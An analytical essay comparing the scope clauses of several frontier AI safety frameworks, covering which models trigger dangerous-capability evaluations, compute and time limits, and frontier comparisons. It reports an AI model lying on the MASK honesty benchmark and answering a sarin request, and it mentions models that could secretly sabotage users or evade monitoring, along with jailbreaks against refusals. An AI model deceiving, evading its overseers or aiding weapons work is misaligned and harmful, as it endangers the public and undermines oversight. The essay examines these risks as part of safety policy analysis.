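Anthropic originally required evaluations after every 4x rise in effective compute, "including if this occurs mid-training", and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent round three days late, and that the delay had improved the tests. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the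 interval to six months to avoid rushed work, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

Anthropic's explanation deserves some suspicion, because a company that wants to release models has an interest in testing them less often. But Anthropic admitted faults in its own tests, and an employee who worked on the policy went further in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The employee wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have changed the result. If so, the quarterly schedule produced poor measurements, and a filter that leaves time for better ones could make a company safer even though it tests fewer models.

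*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the word "routinely". Anthropic promised a full assessment once a preliminary assessment found that six months had passed, but it set no date for the preliminary assessment. The post argues that Anthropic should have promised a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee did not understand the objection. The practical difference is probably small, since anyone can tell when six months have passed, but the post is right that its proposed wording would have been harder to evade.

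### How small steps add up

Anthropic's choice of reference model has a large effect. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model and then releases five more, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. The table shows the results of a 4x test with three different reference models.

| Release | Effective compute | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Compared with the previous release | Compared always with release 0 |
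|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| 1 | 2 | 2x, skip | 2x, skip | 2x, skip |
| 2 | 4 | 4x, full assessment | 2x, skip | 4x, full assessment |
| 3 | 8 | 2x, skip | 2x, skip | 8x, full assessment |
| 4 | 16 | 4x, full assessment | 2x, skip | 16x, full assessment |
| 5 | 32 | 2x, skip | 2x, skip | 32x, full assessment |

When the developer compares each model with the last fully assessed one, it runs a full assessment at every second release, so no model has more than 4 times the effective compute of the last one assessed. If it instead compares each model with its immediate predecessor, it never runs another full assessment, even though release 5 has 32 times the effective compute of the only model it fully assessed. Frequent small releases can cause this even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the tests.

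Anthropic chose the last fully assessed model, which avoids that problem. Comparing with release 0 is stricter because the reference never moves, but the developer eventually has to fully assess every model, so the filter saves no work. Anthropic made one promise with a fixed reference, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It committed to writing a report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model secretly undermines the people using it) for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

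### Naver, Google DeepMind and the calendar

Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024. The company promised to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold, and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. A month earlier, the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had used similar numbers, aiming for an evaluation after every 6x rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped both numbers and said it would regularly evaluate its most powerful models, along with any that might show an exceptional increase over earlier ones. It introduced its current first-deployment rule in the third version.

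Under all these rules, whichever limit a model reaches first triggers the tests. If effective compute grows smoothly by a factor *g* each year, a model takes 12 × log 4 ÷ log *g* months to reach 4x. At tenfold growth a year this is about seven months, so the model reaches Anthropic's six-month limit first. The last column of the table gives the annual growth needed for a model to reach the compute limit first.

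| Rule | Compute limit | Time limit | Months to reach the compute limit at 10x a year | Yearly growth at which the compute limit comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver; Google DeepMind in 2024 | 6x | 3 months | 9.3 | Above 1,296x |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 7.2 | Above 256x |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x | 6 months | 7.2 | Above 16x |

So if growth is smooth, elapsed time triggers the three-month rules in practice. Anthropic's current policy gives 9x a year as an example of ordinary progress, from three times the compute and three times the efficiency. At that rate, a developer reaches 4x in about seven and a half months. Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration, which it would expect from AI systems automating AI research, is 81x a year. A developer would then reach the 4x compute limit in less than four months, well before the six-month limit.

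The compute limit also matters because a developer's progress is rarely smooth. If a company starts a training run ten times as large as the one behind its last assessed model, with the same method, the new run will pass four times the earlier run's compute about 40% of the way through. Anthropic's original rule required an evaluation at that point. A company that evaluated only on scheduled dates could finish the run, and perhaps start using the model, before the next evaluation was due.

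### The test in use: Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Anthropic repeated both parts of the definition in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* and concluded that the new model met neither when compared with Opus 4. This made the whole testing process and the system card optional, as Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, but Anthropic still tested the model and published the card.

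The decision looks reasonable. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 protections as a precaution and had not shown that the model was safe without safeguards. But it applied the same protections to Opus 4.1, so it only had to show that the two models were about equally capable.

Windsurf, a company that makes programming software, reported that Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4 by one standard deviation on its benchmark for junior developers. Customers may still notice a considerable improvement from a model well short of the 4x threshold, and a developer that makes several such releases a year would depend on the six-month limit to trigger the next full assessment.

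### What replaced the test in version 3

A system card from mid-February 2026 still included a section on Anthropic's preliminary assessment process. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic has revised it four times since. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and contains no 4x test or separate preliminary assessment.

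Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify any remaining risk. Each report covers every model Anthropic has publicly deployed by a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, whether or not the model improves on earlier ones. This part of the policy has a wider scope than version 2.2, under which Anthropic could skip further testing of a weaker model. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

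Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. These risks concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy leaves the judgement to Anthropic and gives no number for "significantly", so outsiders can no longer check it, even in principle.

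The reference model has changed as well. Version 2.2 compared a new model with the last one to have a full assessment, but now a model can serve as the reference if its system card includes a risk analysis, which counts as a public analysis. Anthropic usually publishes a system card with each release, so the capability level a new model is compared with can rise with almost every release. This is close to the comparison with the previous release in the table above, where a series of small improvements never leads to a full assessment. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem, because the next report must still cover a model that never counts as "significantly more capable".

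The wait could be almost seven months. If a report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January, Anthropic can leave out a model it releases on 2 January. The next report might not appear until the end of July, and until then the public would have only the model's system card.

For internal models, Anthropic compares risks instead of capabilities. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analysed. Its August 2026 Risk Report included an unreleased system, "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and said staff used the model heavily.

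*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause made the rule for internal models more important, because the rule for publicly deployed models covers few new models while it lasts. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count a release to a few selected customers as public.

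The consequences of meeting the test have changed too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to run a full assessment, and if it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model. Under version 3.4, it has to publish an analysis, which will normally include test results. The company says it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it commits to delaying a model only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

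Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, partly agreed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted. In the scope clause, Anthropic has replaced a measurable trigger that had strong consequences with a vaguer one that has weaker consequences, and has added a regular report that covers more models.

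### Microsoft's leading indicators

Microsoft's February 2026 framework has the same two steps. It covers the company's "most capable" models, which Microsoft tests at least every six months for leading indicators, meaning general abilities that tend to appear before dangerous ones. In the first version, from February 2025, these included scientific and mathematical reasoning, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft runs deeper tests for dangerous capabilities only on models that show frontier capabilities.

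Microsoft's wording differs from Anthropic's. Microsoft seems to use "most capable" to compare a model with the rest of its own range, and this determines which models get the lighter tests. The deeper tests are for models with "frontier capabilities", which describes a level of ability. Microsoft does not appear to tie that level to any of its own earlier models, so the most natural comparison is with the best models of any developer.

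If Microsoft's next model were much better than its last but still trailed the best rival, Anthropic's old test would probably have led to a full assessment, while Microsoft's framework would let the company stop after the leading indicators. If Microsoft instead matched the best rival and then released a string of slightly better models, its framework would require the deeper tests for each one because each would show frontier capabilities, but most would fall short of the 4x rise in Anthropic's old test.

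The six-month schedules also differ. Anthropic treated the passing of six months as a reason to run the full assessment. Microsoft only has to repeat the less intensive tests, so a model could go through them many times without ever getting the deeper ones.

### Abilities that the comparison can miss

A filter saves money by skipping some tests, so it can miss a dangerous ability that its cheap tests don't measure. This risk is greatest for Microsoft's general indicators, because a model might become much better at one step in making a weapon without becoming much better at mathematics or software engineering.

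Anthropic's old test was better in this respect because it used fields related to the risks, but Anthropic planned to combine them into a weighted average. Suppose it gave four fields equal weight and averaged their gains on a logarithmic scale. If a new model improved by 16x in biology and not at all in the other three fields, the average gain would be 2x. That is below the 4x threshold, so the model would not need a full assessment. A developer could avoid this by applying the test to each field separately, but it would then have to do more full assessments.

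The problem has come up since the rewrite, when Anthropic compared new models with its most capable one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the company's frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and that the risk of catastrophe from releasing it remained low. In its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic said much the same about that smaller model, though it also found that Sonnet 5 posed a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic still ran tests on both models, and it is an open question how many of those tests it could leave out because a stronger model had already been through them.

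*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the comparison justifies skipping tests only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos on any relevant measure. Anthropic's card includes two chemical and biological evaluations on which Opus 4.8 did better, one on evading the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic genetic material and the other on making predictions about RNA. Anthropic discounted both results. It may have had good reasons, since a model can beat a slightly better one on a few tests by chance, but the post is right that a model can be no more capable overall and still be more capable at something dangerous.

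The post also objects that Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could help someone make and use such weapons, while the new one covers models that could replace scarce human experts. This objection seems weaker, because replacing an expert sounds harder than helping somebody, so a model below the old threshold should usually be below the new one. The objection would be stronger if Anthropic had lowered the threshold, because the earlier tests would then not show that a model was below the new one.

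The radiological problem that Amazon found in Nova 2.0 Lite may have been a gap of this kind. A developer that uses a filter could look for such gaps by fully assessing a few randomly chosen models that fall below the trigger.

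## Triggers that compare a model with the industry frontier

Some frameworks compare a new model with the best models of any company. The developer's own earlier models are easier to compare with, because the developer has them and has usually tested them. The industry comparison comes from the Seoul commitments, which cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. NVIDIA adopted this definition without the word "match", and Meta left the word out of one part of its first framework.

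For a company a few months behind the leaders, such a clause may exclude every model it ever makes, including dangerous ones.

### NVIDIA's definition of a frontier model

NVIDIA is best known for its AI chips, but it also makes models, including Nemotron, a family of language models that anyone can download. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's safety framework, which took effect in August 2025. NVIDIA does not appear to have replaced it since.

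NVIDIA's framework defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can handle many tasks nobody specified in advance and that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". According to the framework, NVIDIA is not developing any such models.

A model that equals the best one is a frontier model under the Seoul wording but not under NVIDIA's. If two companies tied for the lead, neither would have a frontier model by NVIDIA's definition. The definition would cover an NVIDIA model only if it were the best in the world, and only until a rival matched it.

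The words "in existence" also make the definition hard to apply, because companies keep some of their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them. NVIDIA could build a model that beat every publicly available model and still not know whether it was a frontier model. It is also unclear whether a model must be better than its rivals at everything or only at something.

NVIDIA's general assessment process applies to all its AI products, including software that counts stock in a shop, so in this respect its scope is wider than that of most frameworks. For frontier models specifically, NVIDIA also promises to stress-test them against extreme but plausible scenarios, initially limit access to the weights to essential staff, and restrict customers from fine-tuning them without safeguards in NVIDIA's own software. These additional promises have no effect while NVIDIA has no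 frontier model.

### NVIDIA's five risk levels

The general process starts with a preliminary assessment at the design stage. Staff rate a product from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. The highest rating becomes the product's model risk level, from MR1 to MR5.

| Level | Capabilities (examples) | Intended use (examples) | Autonomy | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Object detection, machine translation | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Answers requests only | Engineers document test results |
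| MR2 | Text generation, speech synthesis | Education, financial services | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Healthcare, transportation, politics | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | Biometric identification, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities" | Defence and security | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment, approved by the business unit's leader |
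| MR5 | "Wide-variety of undefined capabilities" | None listed | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee |

A general-purpose language model could fit several of these rows. If staff describe it as a text generator with no intended industry, it is MR2, and engineers only have to document its test results. If they describe it as having many distinct capabilities, it is MR4. If they call those capabilities undefined, the model is MR5 and goes to a committee. "Undefined" seems the most accurate description, because people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

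Simkin and colleagues treat MR5 as the level for frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of a frontier model. The MR5 row doesn't require a model to beat its rivals, and an agent that acts without user approval is MR5 even if its abilities are modest. The row could therefore include ordinary general-purpose models that NVIDIA does not consider frontier models. If NVIDIA reads the row literally, the framework protects against much more than the definition suggests. If it reserves MR5 for frontier models, no model is MR5, and a general-purpose model needs at most the approval of a business unit's leader.

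Restrictions on use can also lower a model's rating, though ordinary safeguards can't. In NVIDIA's example, an MR5 model becomes MR4 if it is tested within a well-defined set of conditions and then technically confined to them. This is reasonable for a model locked inside a car, since the restriction rules out most of its possible uses. It is less reassuring that the lower rating moves the final decision from an independent committee to the leader of a business unit, who may want to sell the product.

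The restriction can't work for a model that people download, because they can run it however they like. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce the risks of downloadable models. Read consistently, NVIDIA's framework would start a general-purpose model with published weights at MR5 and keep it there.

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying its frequency, severity and how hard it is to notice or predict. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, and doesn't separately count the number of people hurt. This scoring may suit product faults better than mass-casualty weapons. METR also found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, so even an MR5 rating doesn't lead to a test against a stated level of danger.

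### Is Nemotron a frontier model?

NVIDIA's description of Nemotron supports the statement that the company had no frontier models under development. *What Are Frontier Models?*, an NVIDIA glossary page that refers to the company's January 2026 keynote, recommends combining frontier models with open models such as Nemotron. In this setup, software sends simple or specialised questions to a lightweight model and harder ones to a more powerful model. NVIDIA thus presents Nemotron as a cheaper model to use alongside frontier models, which suggests that it does not consider Nemotron the best model in the world.

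But the same page defines frontier models as the most advanced "at a given moment", without requiring them to exceed anything. It also describes Alpamayo, NVIDIA's model for self-driving cars, as part of a suite of frontier models. Alpamayo is a specialised model, so it fits neither the page's definition nor the framework's. This is probably loose marketing language and not an admission about policy, but NVIDIA does use "frontier" much more broadly for its products than in its safety commitments.

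Trailing the leading models also doesn't show that Nemotron is safe. NVIDIA offers Nemotron 3 Nano for complex reasoning, coding and mathematics, and a model with these abilities may be of some help with cyberattacks. The framework's example of a top-priority check before release is Garak, which searches for known ways of tricking a language model. Garak can show that a model is easy to manipulate, but not how much a skilled attacker could achieve with it. NVIDIA lists WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, among the available public tests, but doesn't promise to run it on every model or set a score that would lead to further action.

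NVIDIA built some Nemotron models on Meta's Llama weights, so part of their risk depends on what Meta tested.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and *Our Approach to Frontier AI* linked the framework to the promise Meta had made at Seoul. Meta (2025) gave two definitions of the models the framework covered. The scope section included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the terminology appendix included only models that "exceed" them. A model that tied with the best was therefore covered by the first definition but not the second.

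After deciding that a model was in scope, Meta also compared it with outside models. Before building a model, staff would identify a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies, based on expected capabilities, types of input and output, intended uses and computing needs. During training, they used this class to check whether the new model was developing as expected and to decide which tests and safeguards it might need.

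Meta reserved its critical level, at which it would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. A model could hardly meet this requirement if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. The high level had no such requirement. It covered any model that gave an attacker significant help, and Meta promised not to release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

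The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026 and replaces both definitions. It covers a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment, including internal deployment, if at least one of these is true:

- The model is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models, in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, or loss of control.
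- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Under this definition, a model from a company that trails the field still qualifies if it is better than the company's last model in any of the risk areas. Because Meta compares abilities in each area, a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually good at biology would also qualify. Meta can still leave out a model that it wrongly expects to be weak, since "reasonably likely" depends on a forecast, but the compute limit would cover that model if it were very large.

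Meta now also promises to run its evaluations on the models it uses for comparison and publish the results in its preparedness reports. Under the first version of its framework, Meta could compare its model with an outside model whose dangerous abilities Meta had not measured.

The same revision weakened the wording of Meta's stated responses. The response at the critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response at the high level went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is mostly in the labels, since the first version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard, so a model can reach the high or critical level even if a rival's model would help an attacker just as much.

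### Magic and METR: a frontier fixed in the past

Magic, which develops coding models, set its trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. METR quotes Magic's commitment to develop detailed dangerous-capability evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models, so the trigger was partly a signal to build tests that Magic did not yet have.

Magic's trigger score was close to the industry frontier when Magic chose it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, at 48.8% on the LiveCodeBench problems from April to June of that year. The best models have since passed 80%. A company far behind the leaders could now exceed Magic's trigger score, which is an advantage over a definition that moves with the field.

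Once a developer's models routinely score above 50%, the trigger in effect covers every new model. The benchmark tests only coding, and a coding score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with biological weapons, which Magic's policy lists as a possible risk. The benchmark also gains new problems over time, so 50% on one set may not mean the same as 50% on another.

METR's template, written for developers substantially behind the frontier, addresses some of these weaknesses. The developer uses only benchmarks that take little effort to run while its models are less capable overall than the best models of early 2024, score well below those models and human experts on tests related to the risks, and have no special training on biological or chemical data. If any of these conditions fails, the developer must begin more thorough evaluations. A company can change the placeholder dates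 and scores, but the comparison is with a fixed point in the past.

Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, for example, scored 24% on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR's template gives 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024, and recommends a limit significantly below such reference scores. Under such a limit, Amazon's model would have needed the thorough evaluations, even if the best models of January 2026 were much better. The two scores may come from slightly different testing methods, but the limit is supposed to be low enough to allow for that.

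### G42 and the outside model already judged safe

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in February 2025 and linked it to the Seoul commitments (G42, 2025). It worked on the framework with METR and SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. G42 sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

If a G42 model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have judged below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. The Frontier Model Forum calls this check a relative capability assessment, and most preliminary assessments use the same reasoning. This lets G42 rely on expensive tests that a larger developer has already run.

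G42 compares its models with other companies' models, but not necessarily with the best in the world. The comparison model must be one that someone has tested and found to be below the threshold for dangerous capabilities. Once the leading models cross that threshold, G42 has to use an older or weaker one, so the standard stops rising at about that level.

The rule still relies on another company's judgment. If that company's threshold is higher than G42's, a model could be safe by that company's standard and too dangerous by G42's. As with any preliminary assessment, the benchmarks must also be relevant to each risk, and the outside model must be safe without its safeguards unless G42 uses the same ones.

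### A developer four months behind

Suppose the best model's score on a broad capability index rises steadily by 15 points a year, and one developer is always four months behind the leader. That developer's best model will always score 5 points lower than the leader's.

Suppose also that models become dangerous at 110 points and that testers correctly judge each of the leader's models on release. The last two columns of the table show what happens to the follower under a rule like G42's.

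| Month | Leader | Follower | Does the follower exceed the best? | Is the follower's model dangerous? | Best model judged below the threshold | Result under a rule like G42's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | No | No | 100 | Presumed below |
| 4 | 105 | 100 | No | No | 105 | Presumed below |
| 8 | 110 | 105 | No | No | 105 | Needs its own assessment |
| 12 | 115 | 110 | No | Yes | 105 | Needs its own assessment |
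| 16 | 120 | 115 | No | Yes | 105 | Needs its own assessment |

The follower's model becomes dangerous in month 12, four months after the leader's, and it would reach any other fixed danger level with the same delay. But the follower never exceeds the best model, so a clause like NVIDIA's never covers it. Under G42's rule, the follower has to assess its model in month 8, before it becomes dangerous, because it no longer scores below the best model that testers had cleared.

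With smooth progress, the Seoul wording, "match or exceed", doesn't cover the follower either, because a model that is always 5 points short never matches the best. But companies release models in steps. If the leader releases a model every six months and the follower matches each one four months later, the follower is tied for the lead until the next release. Each of its models qualifies under "match or exceed" on the day it comes out, but none qualifies under "exceeds". If the leader instead releases a model every three months, the follower's models qualify under neither, because the leader has released a better model by the time the follower matches the previous one.

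A developer could try to solve this by covering any model within a certain margin of the best, and it would be better to set that margin in time than in points. For example, the framework could cover any model that would have been the best in the world at some point in the previous year. A margin of, say, 5 points would work at the current pace, but if progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same follower would be 10 points behind and would drop out of scope, even though it would still reach each danger level four months after the leader.

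### Does a follower add any risk?

The usual defence of such clauses is that a follower's model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can create with existing tools. If anyone can already use a model that is 5 points better, an attacker gains nothing from the weaker one. Without the clause, the follower would have to spend scarce staff time on tests, and if it withheld its model, attackers would use the leader's. Simkin and colleagues don't make this argument for NVIDIA, but Meta's "uniquely enable" standard depended on similar reasoning.

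The argument depends on what counts as an existing tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes static baselines, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which change as the world does. A static baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A dynamic baseline adjusts to what others have released, but the Forum warns that it can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the danger that everybody accepts. The Forum considers the choice an open question.

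Several leading developers use fixed baselines for at least some of their thresholds. According to extracts collected by METR, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice making a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for a similar risk. Meta changed its position in 2026. Its first framework covered only "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, and didn't specify whether those tools included other companies' AI models. Its second framework excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so Meta can no longer discount a risk because a rival's model already poses it.

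Meta has not entirely removed the dynamic baseline, though, because it still describes an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If those people had a rival's better model, Meta's model would appear to give no help, even if it would greatly help someone who had only textbooks and the internet.

The marginal-risk argument is weakest when the follower publishes its weights. A leader that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can train away its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw it. An attacker may therefore prefer a slightly less capable model without those restrictions. For models it might release this way, Meta promises to train a version on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. Meta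 also argues, correctly, that open release helps outsiders find risks, but they find them after the weights are public.

The argument is much stronger if someone else has already published the weights of an equally capable model. An attacker can then get the same ability without restrictions, and one more such model changes little.

Safeguards matter for closed models too. Suppose the leader's model scores 115 and reliably refuses to help with weapons, while the follower's scores 110 and often helps. The follower's model adds a lot of risk because an attacker can get more help from it than from the leader's. To show that its model adds little risk, the follower would have to test both models with their safeguards on, which is much of the work the scope clause was supposed to save.

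If every follower argues that its own release adds little risk, each release can strengthen the case for the next. One developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and others treat this as the new baseline and release their own. If the first developer later fixes its safeguards, attackers can still use the other models. Each company may have been right that its own release added little risk, but together they have made the dangerous capability much harder to remove.

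The argument fails in a different way when leading developers restrict access to their strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, and Anthropic has kept its "Model 2" for internal use. If a leader keeps a model private for six months, a follower four months behind would offer the public the same ability two months before the leader does. The follower's marginal risk would be high because ordinary users had no access to anything as good. Its model still wouldn't qualify under NVIDIA's definition because a better one already existed. A comparison with publicly available models would cover it.

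Some risks don't depend on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a company uses a model for its own research and the model evades the company's monitoring, a rival's better model does not reduce the danger. Meta, which added loss of control to its framework in 2026, notes that such risks may be about as likely with internal use as with any other kind of deployment. For these risks, a model behind the frontier needs the same tests as the leading model, because the danger depends on how capable the model is and how well its developer controls it.

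## Frameworks limited to certain releases or uses: xAI and Cohere

A developer can also limit its promises by date, type of release or kind of customer, rather than by comparing its models with others. xAI and Cohere both published frameworks like this in February 2025. xAI's first framework applied only to models that the company had not yet started to build. xAI has replaced it three times since, and now promises a full assessment only once a year. Cohere wrote its framework for models that businesses use, and does not appear to have revised it.

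### The models that xAI's draft left out

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. In a draft Risk Management Framework, xAI wrote that it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development". It planned to release an updated version within three months.

In the draft, xAI said it intended to run those future models on a list of benchmarks before public deployment, and it gave an example limit for each. The example limits were 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), well below the average score of expert virologists, and 30% on the Cybench security challenges. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits, but it left the choice of tests and the final numbers to a later version.

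There is a reasonable case for exempting models already in development. A company writing its first framework may not have its tests ready, and admitting this is better than promising something it can't do. The exemption does little harm if the company soon replaces it.

xAI's exemption covered Grok 3, which came out in the same month as the draft, and Grok 4, which came out in July. In a list of training dates attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it began training both models in about September 2024, five months before the draft. Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 have the same starting date. The first model on the list that xAI began after the draft is Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and by the time xAI released that model in November it had a new framework. By xAI's own dates, the draft never applied to any model that the company released while the draft was current.

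The draft gave a "future version of Grok" as an example of a covered system, but this doesn't bring in Grok 4. xAI used the example to illustrate systems "not currently in development", and Grok 4's training had already begun.

Four models with the same starting date probably share an early stage of training, although xAI gives only approximate dates. A developer that builds this way can keep releasing new models that have been "in development" for a year or more. Outsiders also couldn't apply the clause, because xAI didn't publish the training dates until ten months after the draft. A clause exempting models released before a certain date would have been much easier to check, since release dates are public.

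### The missed deadline and Grok 4

Under its three-month plan, xAI should have published a new version of its framework in May 2025. It released Grok 4 before publishing that version on 20 August, about three months late. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* on 17 July that Grok 4 had come out without a system card. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety work, reported in its 2025 post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI never implemented the draft and published its first model card only in August, along with the new framework. Grok 3 therefore had no card at its release, and Grok 4 was available for more than a month before it had one.

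Grok 4 fell outside the clause, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that without safeguards Grok 4 posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI included this finding in the first version of the model's card. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed the passage within two days without announcing the change, and it isn't clear why.

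AI Lab Watch also reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. A week after xAI published the August framework and claimed to have safeguards, the model still answered a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. It refused a week later. This was one person's informal test, but direct requests are the easiest to block.

The draft might not have prevented any of this even if it had covered Grok 4, because its limits were only examples. Still, xAI had said it intended to test covered models and have adequate safeguards ready before public deployment, and it had made no such statement about Grok 4.

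### "AI models such as Grok"

xAI (2025) dropped the exemption in the August 2025 version. That version covers "AI models such as Grok" and sets no conditions on a model's age, size or ability. The December version has almost the same wording, "xAI's AI models, such as Grok". By then xAI had added "Frontier" to the title, but not to the description of the models.

On paper this is broader than the clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, which all refer to frontier models. It would include small and specialised models. But xAI promised little for the models it covered. It set two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

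- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when the prompt pushes it to lie.

xAI didn't specify when it would run these tests or whether "deployment" included use inside the company. It also dropped the draft's example limits on dangerous knowledge. This was consistent with its new approach to biology and chemistry, which relied on making models refuse dangerous questions instead of showing that they didn't know the answers. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its general refusal policy, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. It set no score at which that would change.

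AI Lab Watch raises several objections to the two conditions. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when a prompt encourages it to. In one test item, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. A model that lies in this role isn't necessarily pursuing its own goals, and a model that is pursuing its own goals could answer honestly throughout the test. The 50% limit is also weaker than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, answered honestly in 14% and was evasive in the rest. A model that lied 49% of the time and was honest 10% of the time would pass.

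The condition on restricted questions is more useful because it measures whether a safeguard works, but xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied when users tried jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). A user who finds one jailbreak that always works can use it for every question, so a low average answer rate would give little protection.

xAI also left itself an exception that depends on the type of release. In both 2025 versions, it wrote that for some releases the expected benefits could outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified. Its example is a model that could be misused for cyberattacks but would help defenders more than attackers if xAI gave it to trusted parties. This is a sensible idea, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Cyber. But xAI didn't name anyone who would make this judgement or set a condition that the trusted parties had to meet.

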